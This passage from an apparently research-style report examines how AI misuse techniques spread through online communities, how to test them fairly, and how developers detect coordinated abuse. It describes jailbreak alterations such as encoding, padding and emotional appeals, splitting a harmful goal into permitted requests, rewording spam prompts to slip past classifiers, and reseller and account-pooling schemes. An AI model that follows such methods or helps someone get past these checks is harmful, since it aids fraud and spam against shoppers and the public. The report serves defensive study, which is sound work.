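| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 58 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake and forged documents | 30 | 5 | 0.18% |
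| Execution | Attacks on banks | 3 | 0 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0 | 0.04% |

The hacking board, the only board in the capability stage, has most of the AI talk, and its members were mentioning AI by April 2018. The first mention in the execution stage came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction stage came in February 2025, 27 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning someone watching the hacking board would get.

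The estimate rests on three mentions in one stage and five in the other. If three mentions fell at random across the 38 months between ChatGPT's release and the end of the data, there would be a 15% chance of none in the first 18 months, so the 18-month delay could easily be luck. The chance of five separate mentions all missing the first 27 months is only about 0.2%, so the 27-month delay looks more meaningful. But if all five came from one conversation, the chance would be 29%. The researchers also accept that people who carry out fraud may not discuss their tools on a semi-public forum.

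Both figures also measure delays in discussing AI in general. A post about deepfakes on one board and a post about ChatGPT on another don't show that a technique moved between them, so neither figure is strictly a diffusion lag.

The study identifies people who could carry techniques from board to board. Only 8.8% of users were active in three or more stages, but they wrote 48.4% of all posts and comments. A third of these users stayed within the first three stages, where the boards shared far more members than chance would predict. The last three stages shared fewer members than expected, which might slow the spread of a method among them. Sundriyal and colleagues counted where people posted but did not check whether they brought techniques with them.

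### Prompt and skill marketplaces

By late 2023, users of prompt-sharing websites had begun to package jailbreaks with models and release them as ready-made services, so a visitor could use a jailbreak without seeing it. Shen and colleagues describe how forums and chat groups were becoming places to promote these services.

Agent skills take this further because they let a buyer install a whole workflow. Marketplaces such as ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory distribute them, according to *Context Matters* (2026). When Zhu and colleagues copied the catalogue of another marketplace, SkillsMP, it listed more than 2 million skills, four times as many as six months earlier. Hughes and colleagues report that users of cybercrime forums were also heavily requesting and advertising skills in 2026.

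Skills are hard to trace because they usually include no record of where they came from. Some accounts collect other people's skills and republish them in bulk. When Zhu and colleagues left out the ten accounts with the most skills, the share of skills with a near-copy fell from 66.8% to 56.1%, so bulk republishing explains only part of the copying. For 67% of the skills that shared a name with others, at least one of the others was more complete, judged by length, amount of code and amount of instruction. The version a team sees first may therefore differ a good deal from the one people end up using.

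A few people can account for much of the supply. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 and attributed 54.1% of the malicious activity to one actor, who used templates to imitate well-known brands. The platforms took down all 157 after the researchers reported them. Marketplaces also scan skills automatically, but *Context Matters* cautions that the high share they flag may reflect false alarms, so a count of flagged skills is a poor measure of misuse.

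These studies examine skills that steal data or hijack a user's agent. They show how quickly people copy and repackage a skill, but not how many marketers use skills to bend AI tools.

### Testing a proposed life cycle

A marketing technique plausibly goes through five steps. Someone tries it in private, sells it as a secret, sees it appear in a public tutorial, sees someone else package it as a tool, and abandons it once too many people are using it. The table compares each step with the evidence, and the ratings are judgements.

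| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private trial | Requests on Discord not to share "Anarchy" | Weak, because the prompts were already circulating |
| Paid secret | Sellers who keep their best prompts for paying members | Good that it happens, none on how long it lasts |
| Public tutorial | Free guides on forums and YouTube | Strong |
| Packaged tool | Jailbreak services, memory-planting plugins, agent skills | Strong |
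| Saturation | Falling income reported by spam bloggers | Moderate, because it relies on their own accounts |

No documented technique passes through all five steps in order. The first known "Do Anything Now" prompt was posted publicly on Reddit. Its author may have tried it in private first, but there is no sign of a paid stage. The plugins that plant instructions in an assistant's memory were publicly available when researchers found them, and nobody has shown that a paid group had the method earlier.

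The best evidence that techniques are sold before they are given away comes from cybercrime forums, where Hughes and colleagues saw methods follow this order. A team that relies on free tutorials would therefore tend to find techniques late.

Techniques can also end for reasons other than saturation. Jailbreaks often end because a developer blocks them. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the larger groups, and 39 succeeded less than 10% of the time on OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Most of the 131 groups of jailbreaks seem to have ended because hardly anyone picked them up, so the five-step story describes only the few techniques that succeed.

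Hughes and colleagues use a different model, taken from earlier research on cybercrime. It has six parts: the conditions that make a scheme possible, barriers to entry, ways to grow, bottlenecks, weak or absent defenders, and saturation. This model better explains why a scheme stays small. In romance fraud, for example, one bottleneck is that victims can easily expose chatbots. But the model doesn't cover who learns a method first, which is what a team studying paid groups wants to know. Such a team could record the dates of whichever of the five steps it observes and leave the others blank.

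### Inventors, teachers, packagers and buyers

Four roles are worth recording separately. An inventor works out a method, a teacher explains it, a packager turns it into something people can use without understanding it, and a buyer pays for the result. One person may fill several roles.

Inventors are the hardest to identify. Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared jailbreaks, 632 of them only once. Another 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active of these posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to new models. These 28 accounts probably improved many of the prompts they shared, but any of them could have found the original idea elsewhere.

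Some ideas may come from outside these communities. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in groups devoted to jailbreaking. It suggests that academic research may be the only source of novel and highly complex jailbreaks, and that publishing one could let it spread rapidly. This is less of a concern for marketing techniques, because a simple idea, such as planting an instruction in an assistant's memory with one plain sentence, can be new and profitable.

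Teachers are much easier to find, because they have to advertise. A teacher can also affect the output of many people at once, as the Sri Lankan academy did.

Packagers may have the widest reach relative to their numbers, since one actor was behind half of the malicious skill activity. They are also a practical target, because a team can search for the wording that copies of a tool share, and a marketplace can remove every copy it recognises. The packager can then republish the tool under a new name, so the search has to continue after the removal.

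Very little is known about buyers. Piet and colleagues simulated demand for jailbreaks without observing any buyers. They assumed that half of the choices came from novices, who pick whatever is already popular, and half from experienced users, who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. Buyers' questions in a group's discussion board would be better evidence. When several buyers ask in the same week why a method has stopped working, the team can also estimate when it failed, which the seller has no reason to announce.

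## Testing shared techniques and comparing them with laboratory red-teaming

Useless techniques spread too, so showing that a technique works requires testing it, not just tracing it from venue to venue. The published evidence on testing comes from public chat servers, open forums, news reports and AI developers' documents. None of it covers techniques taken from inside a paid community.

### Designing a fair test

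Testers should write down what counts as success before testing. "The prompt gets past the safeguards" is too vague, because a model can partly comply, such as by writing a fake review but labelling it as a sample. Someone who decides afterwards whether that counts can make almost any prompt look effective. "The model writes an unlabelled review, in the voice of a buyer, that someone could post unchanged" leaves much less room for interpretation. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which ones came from the technique.

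The test also needs a control, which shows what happens without the technique. For a jailbreak, the control is the same request in plain words. If the model grants the plain request 90% of the time, a jailbreak that also succeeds 90% of the time has bypassed nothing. This check would quickly have shown that the "forbidden" business prompts on Threads didn't bypass anything either. For a rewritten web page, the control is a similar page left unchanged, since the assistant's developer may have updated the model or its search tool in the meantime.

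Models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. A single success shows only that the prompt can work. A short run of failures is also weak evidence, because a prompt that fails 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate of about 10%.

Testers should record the date, the exact model version, the account type, whether memory was on, and how they reached the model, which can greatly affect the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests sent with no standing instructions through the API, the direct connection that programs use. In the claude.ai app, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, the figure was 99.53%. A tester using the API would have seen about 11 times as many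 failures as one using the app.

Finally, testers should repeat the test later. Gasmi and colleagues designed PrompTrend to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, though they have not yet reported any retests. That schedule would suit a method for getting web pages cited, but a jailbreak that lasts three days needs daily tests in its first week.

### From 12 mentions to 18

Suppose a seller claims that rewriting a company's page will get its brand into more AI answers. A tester asks an assistant for recommendations 100 times before the change, and the brand appears in 12 answers. After the change, it appears in 18 out of 100. The seller could truthfully advertise a 50% increase.

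The rise is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if the tester repeated the whole exercise, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100) = 0.050, or 5 points

The 95% interval, the rise plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −4 to +16 points. The rewrite may have helped a lot, done nothing or made things slightly worse, so the claim is unproved. The tester would need about 550 answers before the change and 550 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 12% to 18%.

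Even this is optimistic, because it treats each answer as independent evidence. Answers to the same question tend to mention the same brands. Suppose the tester asked ten questions ten times each before the change, and ten different questions ten times each after it. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.3, each set of 100 answers would provide only as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between −13 and +25 points. Testers would do better to ask many different questions, and to use the same ones before and after the change.

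A control could weaken the claim further. If a rival whose page hadn't changed went from 10 mentions to 15 over the same period, something else probably helped both brands. The estimated effect of the rewrite would then be a gain of 1 point, with an interval from about −12 to +14 (again treating the answers as independent).

Sellers who test many rewrites can also find one that seems to work by chance. A seller who tests 40 useless rewrites can expect one of them to show a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero. Testing that rewrite again on fresh answers, and ignoring the original result, corrects for this.

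### What happened when researchers tested 198 community prompts

Gasmi and colleagues ran a far larger test on the 198 prompts that PrompTrend had collected. They altered each prompt in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding the text, padding it with harmless material or adding an emotional appeal. They sent the altered prompts to nine commercial models, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Of the responses, 52.9% were clear refusals, 2.0% contained harmful content and 44.9% were "neutral", meaning ambiguous or partly compliant. The rest were technical errors.

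| Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Success on all models | Success on Claude models | Success on OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The researchers also gave each prompt a risk score from 0 to 100. The full score has six parts: potential harm, sophistication, popularity in the community, the range of models affected, survival after updates, and speed of spread. The study used only the first three, weighted equally, and no prompt scored above 47. Prompts in the "low" band (0 to 33) succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those in the "moderate" band (34 to 66).

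Those two figures seem incompatible with an overall success rate of 2.0%. They probably count an altered prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models, while the 2.0% counts each model separately. Anyone quoting a success rate from the study should therefore specify how successes were counted.

The design has more serious problems. The rates in the table are averages over 71 alterations that the researchers added to the prompts, and an alteration can ruin a working prompt as easily as improve it. The 2.8% for Discord therefore doesn't measure how often a prompt copied unchanged from Discord works. The study also didn't test the same requests without a jailbreak, so we can't tell how many of the successes needed one.

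Duplicate prompts may also have distorted the rates. Testing 198 prompts with 71 alterations on nine models takes 126,522 runs, but the researchers report 199,368 and attribute the extra runs to retries after technical failures. However, 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 prompts before removing duplicates. If they tested all 312, prompts posted in several places were counted more than once.

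The risk bands are also less convincing than they appear. The top band originally included every prompt scoring 40 or more. However, prompts scoring 42 to 47 succeeded less often than those scoring 34 to 41, so the researchers redrew the bands and put both groups in "moderate". Success rates now rise from one band to the next, but only a test on new prompts could show whether the score predicts success. The paper also gives the same test statistic, 892.4, for three different comparisons, which is almost certainly a mistake.

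### Do such low rates support strong conclusions?

Gasmi and colleagues conclude that more capable models are not necessarily safer, that psychological manipulation is the "dominant threat vector", and that the most effective attacks come from Discord.

The best-supported conclusion is that being newer or more capable doesn't determine how well a model resists these prompts, because a single counterexample is enough to show this. Claude 4 Sonnet gave harmful responses 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's models showed the opposite trend, with GPT-4.5 at 0.6%, the lowest rate of the nine models. The differences may come from how each company trained its models.

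The case for psychological manipulation is weaker. Emotional appeals were the most successful alteration, at 4.9%, but padding a prompt with harmless text reached 4.4%. Base64, a standard way of encoding text, reached 2.7%. These figures support the narrower claim that emotional appeals worked better than encoding, but they don't measure which method people use most or which does the most harm.

Discord leads GitHub by 1.5 points, and the researchers acknowledge that the differences between platforms are small in practice. Their statistics treat each run as separate evidence, although the GitHub figure is based on 36 prompts. A few unusually good or bad prompts could account for much of the gap.

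Even a 2% success rate is not reassuring. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough for a person who wants one forbidden answer. A marketer who needs 10,000 fake reviews couldn't rely on those odds. But an average of 2% could also come from one prompt that always works and 49 that never do, and the marketer would need only the one that works. A more useful study would report how often each prompt worked as posted, then retest the best altered versions on fresh runs.

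Testers would also have to repeat the work for each developer's models, because only 12 of the 71 alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time on two or more model families.

### What communities reveal that jailbreak tests miss

Red-teamers usually test whether they can make a model produce something its developer forbids. Practitioner communities instead provide evidence of what people find worth doing.

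Much of the reported misuse of generative AI requires no trick. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early survey by researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, collected 191 cases from news and social media between January 2023 and March 2024. It separated cases in which people exploited what a system can ordinarily do, such as imitating a voice or writing in bulk, from attacks on the system itself, such as jailbreaks. Nearly nine in ten cases were of the first kind. All the jailbreaks and prompt injections came from research, and the survey found only two attacks on AI systems outside research.

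The most common goal was influencing public opinion (27%), followed by making money (21%). People trying to make money mostly mass-produced cheap articles, books and product advertisements, or sold sexual images of people who had not consented. Marchal and colleagues also noticed newer practices, such as undisclosed AI-generated political publicity, that often did not violate any developer's terms.

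The survey probably undercounts jailbreaks, as the paper acknowledges, because reporters who see a fake video rarely see the prompt behind it. During roughly the same period, Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from public sites. The survey is therefore good evidence that a lot of misuse needs no jailbreak, but it doesn't establish that jailbreaks were rare.

Testing one product at a time can also miss techniques that chain several tools together. The tutorial that the creator in Pakistan sent to reporters used a different company's product for each step, so each company could test its own step and find little wrong. Similarly, a tester with one legitimate account won't discover that a banned user can buy a resold account the same day. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 212 services selling access to jailbroken models, all of which ran on eight underlying services.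 A developer would learn more from testing those eight than from testing a sample of the 212.

The people harmed may also not be the ones using the model, such as someone whose face appears in a faked nude or a shopper who trusts a fake review. A tester who judges only whether an answer could hurt the user would overlook both.

Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that laboratory jailbreak studies are "a poor guide" to what criminals will adopt. Experienced researchers with plenty of computing power can do things that forum users can't. Even a method that works may not improve anyone's business, and it may cost more than the ready-made scripts people already use. Hughes and colleagues compare these studies to research on Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of it. Security researchers know the attack well, but it hardly features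 in everyday cybercrime.

Evidence from inside the industry supports this argument. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that simple methods often work as well as sophisticated ones that use a model's internal calculations to construct an attack. Jailbreaks written by hand also circulate on forums much more widely than the computer-generated strings that get so much academic attention. The team cites a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a phishing detector, in which attackers relied on tricks like cropping or stretching a company's logo.

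But these lessons come from a red team, so the narrowness is a choice rather than a defect of the method. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a possible harm and working back to the ways of causing it. In one case they built an automated telephone-style scammer. They got a language model to do the task, then connected it to a program that turned speech into text and another that read its replies in a natural-sounding voice. A test of the model alone would miss this sort of chain, though the case showed only that such a system was possible and included no count of people deceived.

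They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which runs a fixed set of questions and can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) survey how companies and researchers use the term "red-teaming". They accept that the practice can be valuable, but think that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

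### What red-teaming reveals that forums can't

The case against relying on communities is just as strong. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before communities can post about it. Some dangers are also too severe to wait and see whether people act on them. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model with looser safeguards, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Developers would still need to test for that danger even if no forum thread mentioned such weapons.

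Advanced hacking raises the same problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Low-skilled forum users may not know how to use that ability, but a few skilled people could do great damage with it, and they have little reason to discuss their plans where strangers can read them.

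Gasmi and colleagues suggest that the most serious jailbreaks stay out of public channels, which would explain why none of the jailbreaks they studied scored above 47. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because a badly designed score would produce the same result.

A method too difficult for most people can quickly become easy. Forum sellers charged for faked nudes in 2023, but by early 2026 untrained users could make similar pictures with Grok. Laboratory tests can show that a model can produce such images, and the sellers' 2023 advertisements showed that people would pay for them. Together, this evidence justified testing every new image generator for this abuse well before 2026.

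Developers should usually use evidence from these communities to choose which marketing misuse to test, because the harm depends on many people finding a method worthwhile. For biological weapons and advanced hacking, they should test whatever a capable attacker could attempt, whether or not anyone is discussing it.

### What the system cards of September 2026 cover

System cards show how much of this developers test before release. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, the closest match to practitioner communities' activity is a set of tests on influence operations. It replaced an earlier set on fake accounts, bot networks and astroturfing (making a campaign look like spontaneous public support). Each of its 16 scenarios is used to generate ten conversations, in which a second model plays a user who gradually reveals a deceptive purpose while asking for ordinary-looking work, such as debugging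 code or sorting posts. Partial help towards a harmful result counts as a failure.

Anthropic reports that in one of these tests the model helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to write a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts. A bot operator selling supplements would want the schedule and the invented activity as much as a political operator would. In a separate test, a version of the model without safeguards ran whole influence campaigns and scored high enough to suggest a risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

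The card has sections on elections, child safety, mental health and cybersecurity, but none on spam, search manipulation or abuse across accounts. The overall figures for harmful requests combine 16 policy areas, so they can't show how well the model handles spam, even if one of those areas includes it.

The influence tests also evaluate each conversation separately, and Anthropic ran them without the monitoring it uses on real traffic, so they can't show whether the company would notice one person spreading a job across 50 accounts.

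Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software attacks. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, they had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, so the model never received the overall goal. Four of those ten produced a working attack, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. A similar exercise could test fake reviews, with one model writing the text and another tool matching it to products and accounts.

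OpenAI built some of its tests from difficult conversations with real users, so those tests are closer to what people try in practice. Its fixed set of jailbreak tests covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. It also tested how agents (AI systems that take actions for a user) respond to harmful requests, including requests for help committing fraud.

OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which it tested on self-harm and violence. The same approach might catch a marketer who splits a job into small pieces across conversations. Catching someone who uses 50 accounts is harder, because the system first has to link the accounts.

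Both companies test prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in material that an AI system reads while doing a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. These tests are relevant to marketing but leave important gaps. The "summarise with AI" buttons described earlier put their instruction where the user's own words would normally go, so the model has little way of telling who wrote it. A false article about an imaginary product, such as the Apollo-9 wristband, needs no hidden instruction, so an assistant that resisted every injection could still recommend the product.

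### Turning a community finding into a test case

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of their tests by the system, the person using it, the methods, the weakness those methods exploit, and the impact. The table applies these five categories to the invented coding-sheet entry about fake buyer reviews and adds what a fair test needs.

| Part of the test | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Impact | Shoppers trust reviews by people who never bought the product |
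| System | A chat assistant connected to a spreadsheet of 200 invented products |
| Person | An affiliate marketer with no technical skill |
| Method | Ordinary copywriting requests, one for each product |
| Weakness | Each request looks like normal advertising work |
| Outcome | The share of products for which the assistant writes a review ready to post, although the conversation makes clear that there was no buyer |
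| Control | A plain request for a fake review of the same product |
| Harmless comparison | A real customer asks for help turning notes into a review |
| Retest | After every model update, and whenever a new version of the method appears |

The impact comes first because it determines whether the test is worth running. A team that starts with a clever prompt may spend a week getting a model to do something harmless. Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise against testing methods that are beyond a model's abilities, since a small model that can't read encoded text won't follow encoded instructions. The person in a test can be someone who means no harm, such as a website owner using a plugin that adds "summarise with AI" buttons, and a test of those plugins should include such a person.

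The harmless comparison detects models that pass the main test by refusing everything. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the share of fake-review requests that succeed from 80% to 20%, but also refuses 30% of requests from genuine customers. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are for fake reviews, the safeguard stops 60 more of them and refuses 2,970 genuine requests. A developer would probably do better to look for accounts that ask for hundreds of reviews.

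Testers should keep the original prompt in a locked file and write several new versions that do the same job in different words. Otherwise a developer may block one phrase and conclude that the problem is fixed. It also helps to withhold some versions from the people training the model. OpenAI did something similar in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

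Tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models passed them too easily. A team can run an easy test less often than every update, but it should keep the test because community members may find a new way to make the same method work.

Abuse spread across accounts needs a different test. A developer could set up 20 test accounts on its own system and mix them with ordinary traffic. Each account would make ten requests that look harmless individually but together form one campaign of spam reviews. Staff who don't know which accounts are fake would then try to find them. The developer should record how many of the 20 they link together, how long it takes and how many unrelated customers they wrongly flag. Outsiders would need the developer's permission, since opening 20 accounts to imitate a spammer could break its terms.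 Nobody should post the reviews on a real shopping site.

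## Finding the misuse in usage records and choosing a response

A test can show that a technique works, but not how many people use it. An AI developer can find that out from its usage records, meaning the conversations, account details and traffic data it holds. Most of the evidence here comes from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published about misuse of their products. The companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't check the records. None of the cases below started with a lead from a paid marketing community.

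### Following a lead into the records, and out again

A forum post usually describes a method without naming the accounts that use it, so the developer first has to work out what traces the method would leave. In the earlier example, the seller's prompt turns product listings into fake reviews. Buyers who paste in the prompt unchanged will leave its exact wording in the records, and those who rewrite it will still ask for the same kind of text hundreds of times. Accounts run by one operator may also share a payment card or a network address.

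Searching for the exact wording is quick but misses edited versions, while searching for the task also brings up many honest shopkeepers who want help with product descriptions. It makes sense to start with the wording, see what else the matching accounts have in common, and then search for that.

Account details can connect a user to activity elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that wrote phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or other information. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In another investigation, scammers who were probably in Cambodia texted an OpenAI investigator by chance, so the company saw both their use of ChatGPT and the messages a target received. The text led to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen people appeared to be discussing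 investments, but the scammers had written all the parts and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

Leads also come from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, probably Russian, that produced articles about African politics, many of them published under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages that carried some of the material.

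An investigation can also start with usage records and then look for the generated material online. OpenAI's staff took comments that a Russian-linked network had generated in batches and found exact matches on X and Telegram. The accounts that posted them appeared to come from different parts of the world.

When many accounts use the same marketing prompt, the developer could search forums and tool shops for whoever is selling it, because a popular template can look a lot like a bot network. If all 3,500 members of a paid group pasted in the same lesson, the records would show 3,500 accounts doing the same thing, though each might belong to a different person with an ordinary business.

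### How Clio groups conversations

A search for known methods won't find one that nobody has reported. Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for. The company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced it. The system works in five steps, as described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*:

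1. **Extract features.** Clio records facts about each conversation. It can count the number of turns directly, while a model writes a short description of the topic or task.
2. **Cluster.** Like Hughes and colleagues' topic model, Clio converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning. A method called k-means then places a set number of centres among them, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
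3. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. **Build a hierarchy.** Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. **Explore.** Analysts browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by features such as how often Claude refused.

The research version of Clio has four privacy barriers. Models leave out private details when they describe conversations, and again when they summarise groups of them. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any group whose summary still contains something private. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private data reached the finished groups.

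The safety version drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. There are good reasons for this, since Anthropic can't ban an account it can't identify, and a minimum size could hide a small spam ring. But the reassuring audit result doesn't apply to safety searches, where privacy depends much more on who has access and what they may do with it. Anthropic does disclose the difference to users, in Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

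Clio cost $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations in 2024. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, it recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test didn't measure what share of abuse Clio finds. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. It may also miss a job that someone has split between several companies' models.

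Clio can also start from a topic. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics and then clustered only those. A developer could follow up a forum lead about product reviews the same way, by selecting every conversation on that topic and looking for unusual groups among them.

### A spam network whose conversations broke no rules

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam. Clio had grouped a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. The accounts did almost nothing else, so they formed an "island" on Clio's map, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*.

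Anthropic already searched for words that spammers often use and had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect spam, but the operators seem to have worded their prompts to get past both. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, decided they were coordinated and removed them. Miles McCain, one of Clio's developers, told Platformer that generating keywords for your own blog is fine, and that the problem comes "when you're doing it across tons of accounts, abusively, for free".

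A red-teamer who tested the same prompts would have found nothing to report. But the published descriptions don't give the number of accounts or the evidence that linked them, so outsiders can't tell how strong the case was. Similar prompts could have come from many customers of one seller, though the automation makes a single operator more likely.

Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases. In one, several accounts were reselling access to Claude without permission. In the other, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, which Anthropic forbids. The company says it doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but removed these because they were coordinated.

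### Commercial misuse in the companies' threat reports

OpenAI's two reports describe some operations that look like marketing businesses. The October 2025 report covers the return of "Stop News", a Russian operation. OpenAI had disrupted it a year earlier and thought it was consistent with the work of a marketing company. Its operators used ChatGPT to write video scripts praising Russia's role in Africa, translate them into French and add search-optimised descriptions. They also wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

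The February 2026 report describes a campaign to defend an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. An operator for hire in Pakistan produced part of the campaign, under instructions that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Most of the comments were replies to the campaign's own articles, and its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions.

The earlier report stresses that many of the requests were ordinary, such as translating a text or building a website. In the later report, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and OpenAI attributes much of the difference to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This fits the evidence on GEO, where getting an article onto the right website mattered more than posting more articles. A developer who can see the text being written usually can't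 see which accounts will spread it.

The reports give weaker evidence of harm. OpenAI estimated that one romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and could not verify their claims.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, from hacking to weapons, but not search spam. The closest case is a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 AI personas, with no reliable way to tell them from the real people on the apps. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no individual exchange revealed the deception, so the evidence of abuse lay outside the conversation, as it did with the spam network.

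The studio got its access to Claude through resellers, who make investigations harder. In a separate case, Anthropic found that what looked like one user was a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The reseller had logged in through proxies also used by a group of banned accounts.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes tools that could support this trade. Some pool accounts from several AI companies behind a single connection, which can hide how any one customer uses them. Others open accounts automatically to collect free credits. Google's examples involve hackers linked to China, but many of the tools are publicly available, so a spammer could use them too. Google suggests that AI companies look for network data associated with pooling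 services.

None of this shows how common commercial misuse is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer has 40,000 marketing accounts, 40 of which belong to a spam network. The developer has a signal that catches 90% of the network's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Network accounts flagged: 0.90 × 40 = 36
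- Other accounts flagged: 0.01 × 39,960 ≈ 400
- Share of flags that are right: 36 ÷ 436 ≈ 8%

The signal is accurate in both respects, yet 11 out of 12 flagged accounts have nothing to do with the network, because honest accounts are so numerous that even a small error rate flags many of them. If the developer automatically banned every flagged account, it would cut off 400 honest customers to remove 36 spammers.

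Human review helps a lot, but 436 reviews of 15 minutes each would take 109 hours, and reviewers make mistakes. If they caught 90% of the spam accounts and mistook 5% of the honest ones for spam, the developer would ban about 32 spammers and 20 honest customers. Nearly four in ten bans would still be wrong, so banned users need a way to appeal. The ban notice should say what kind of behaviour led to it, since a marketing agency may have a good reason for running 30 accounts for 30 clients.

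Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. That rate isn't a reliable measure of how many bans were wrong, because some people who are wrongly banned never appeal, and a second reviewer who sees the same evidence can repeat the first one's mistake.

An outside lead can improve these odds by narrowing the search. Suppose a forum post reveals the template the network uses, and only 1,000 of the 40,000 accounts have ever used it, including all 40 in the network. The same signal would flag 36 network accounts and about 10 others, so nearly 80% of its flags would be correct. That share might be lower in practice, because honest users of the template resemble the spammers more than the average customer does.

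Grouping the flagged accounts can also save time, because reviewers can examine 36 closely linked accounts together. Most false alarms should be scattered, but some can form groups too. When Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers, it found that they often wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A group of similar flagged conversations therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a conspiracy. In 2024 Anthropic said that it took no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

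### Keeping a detector up to date

Detectors get worse as people change their methods. Piet and colleagues measured this using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own verdicts on new prompts as labels instead of asking people to label them. With false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for one that was never updated. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

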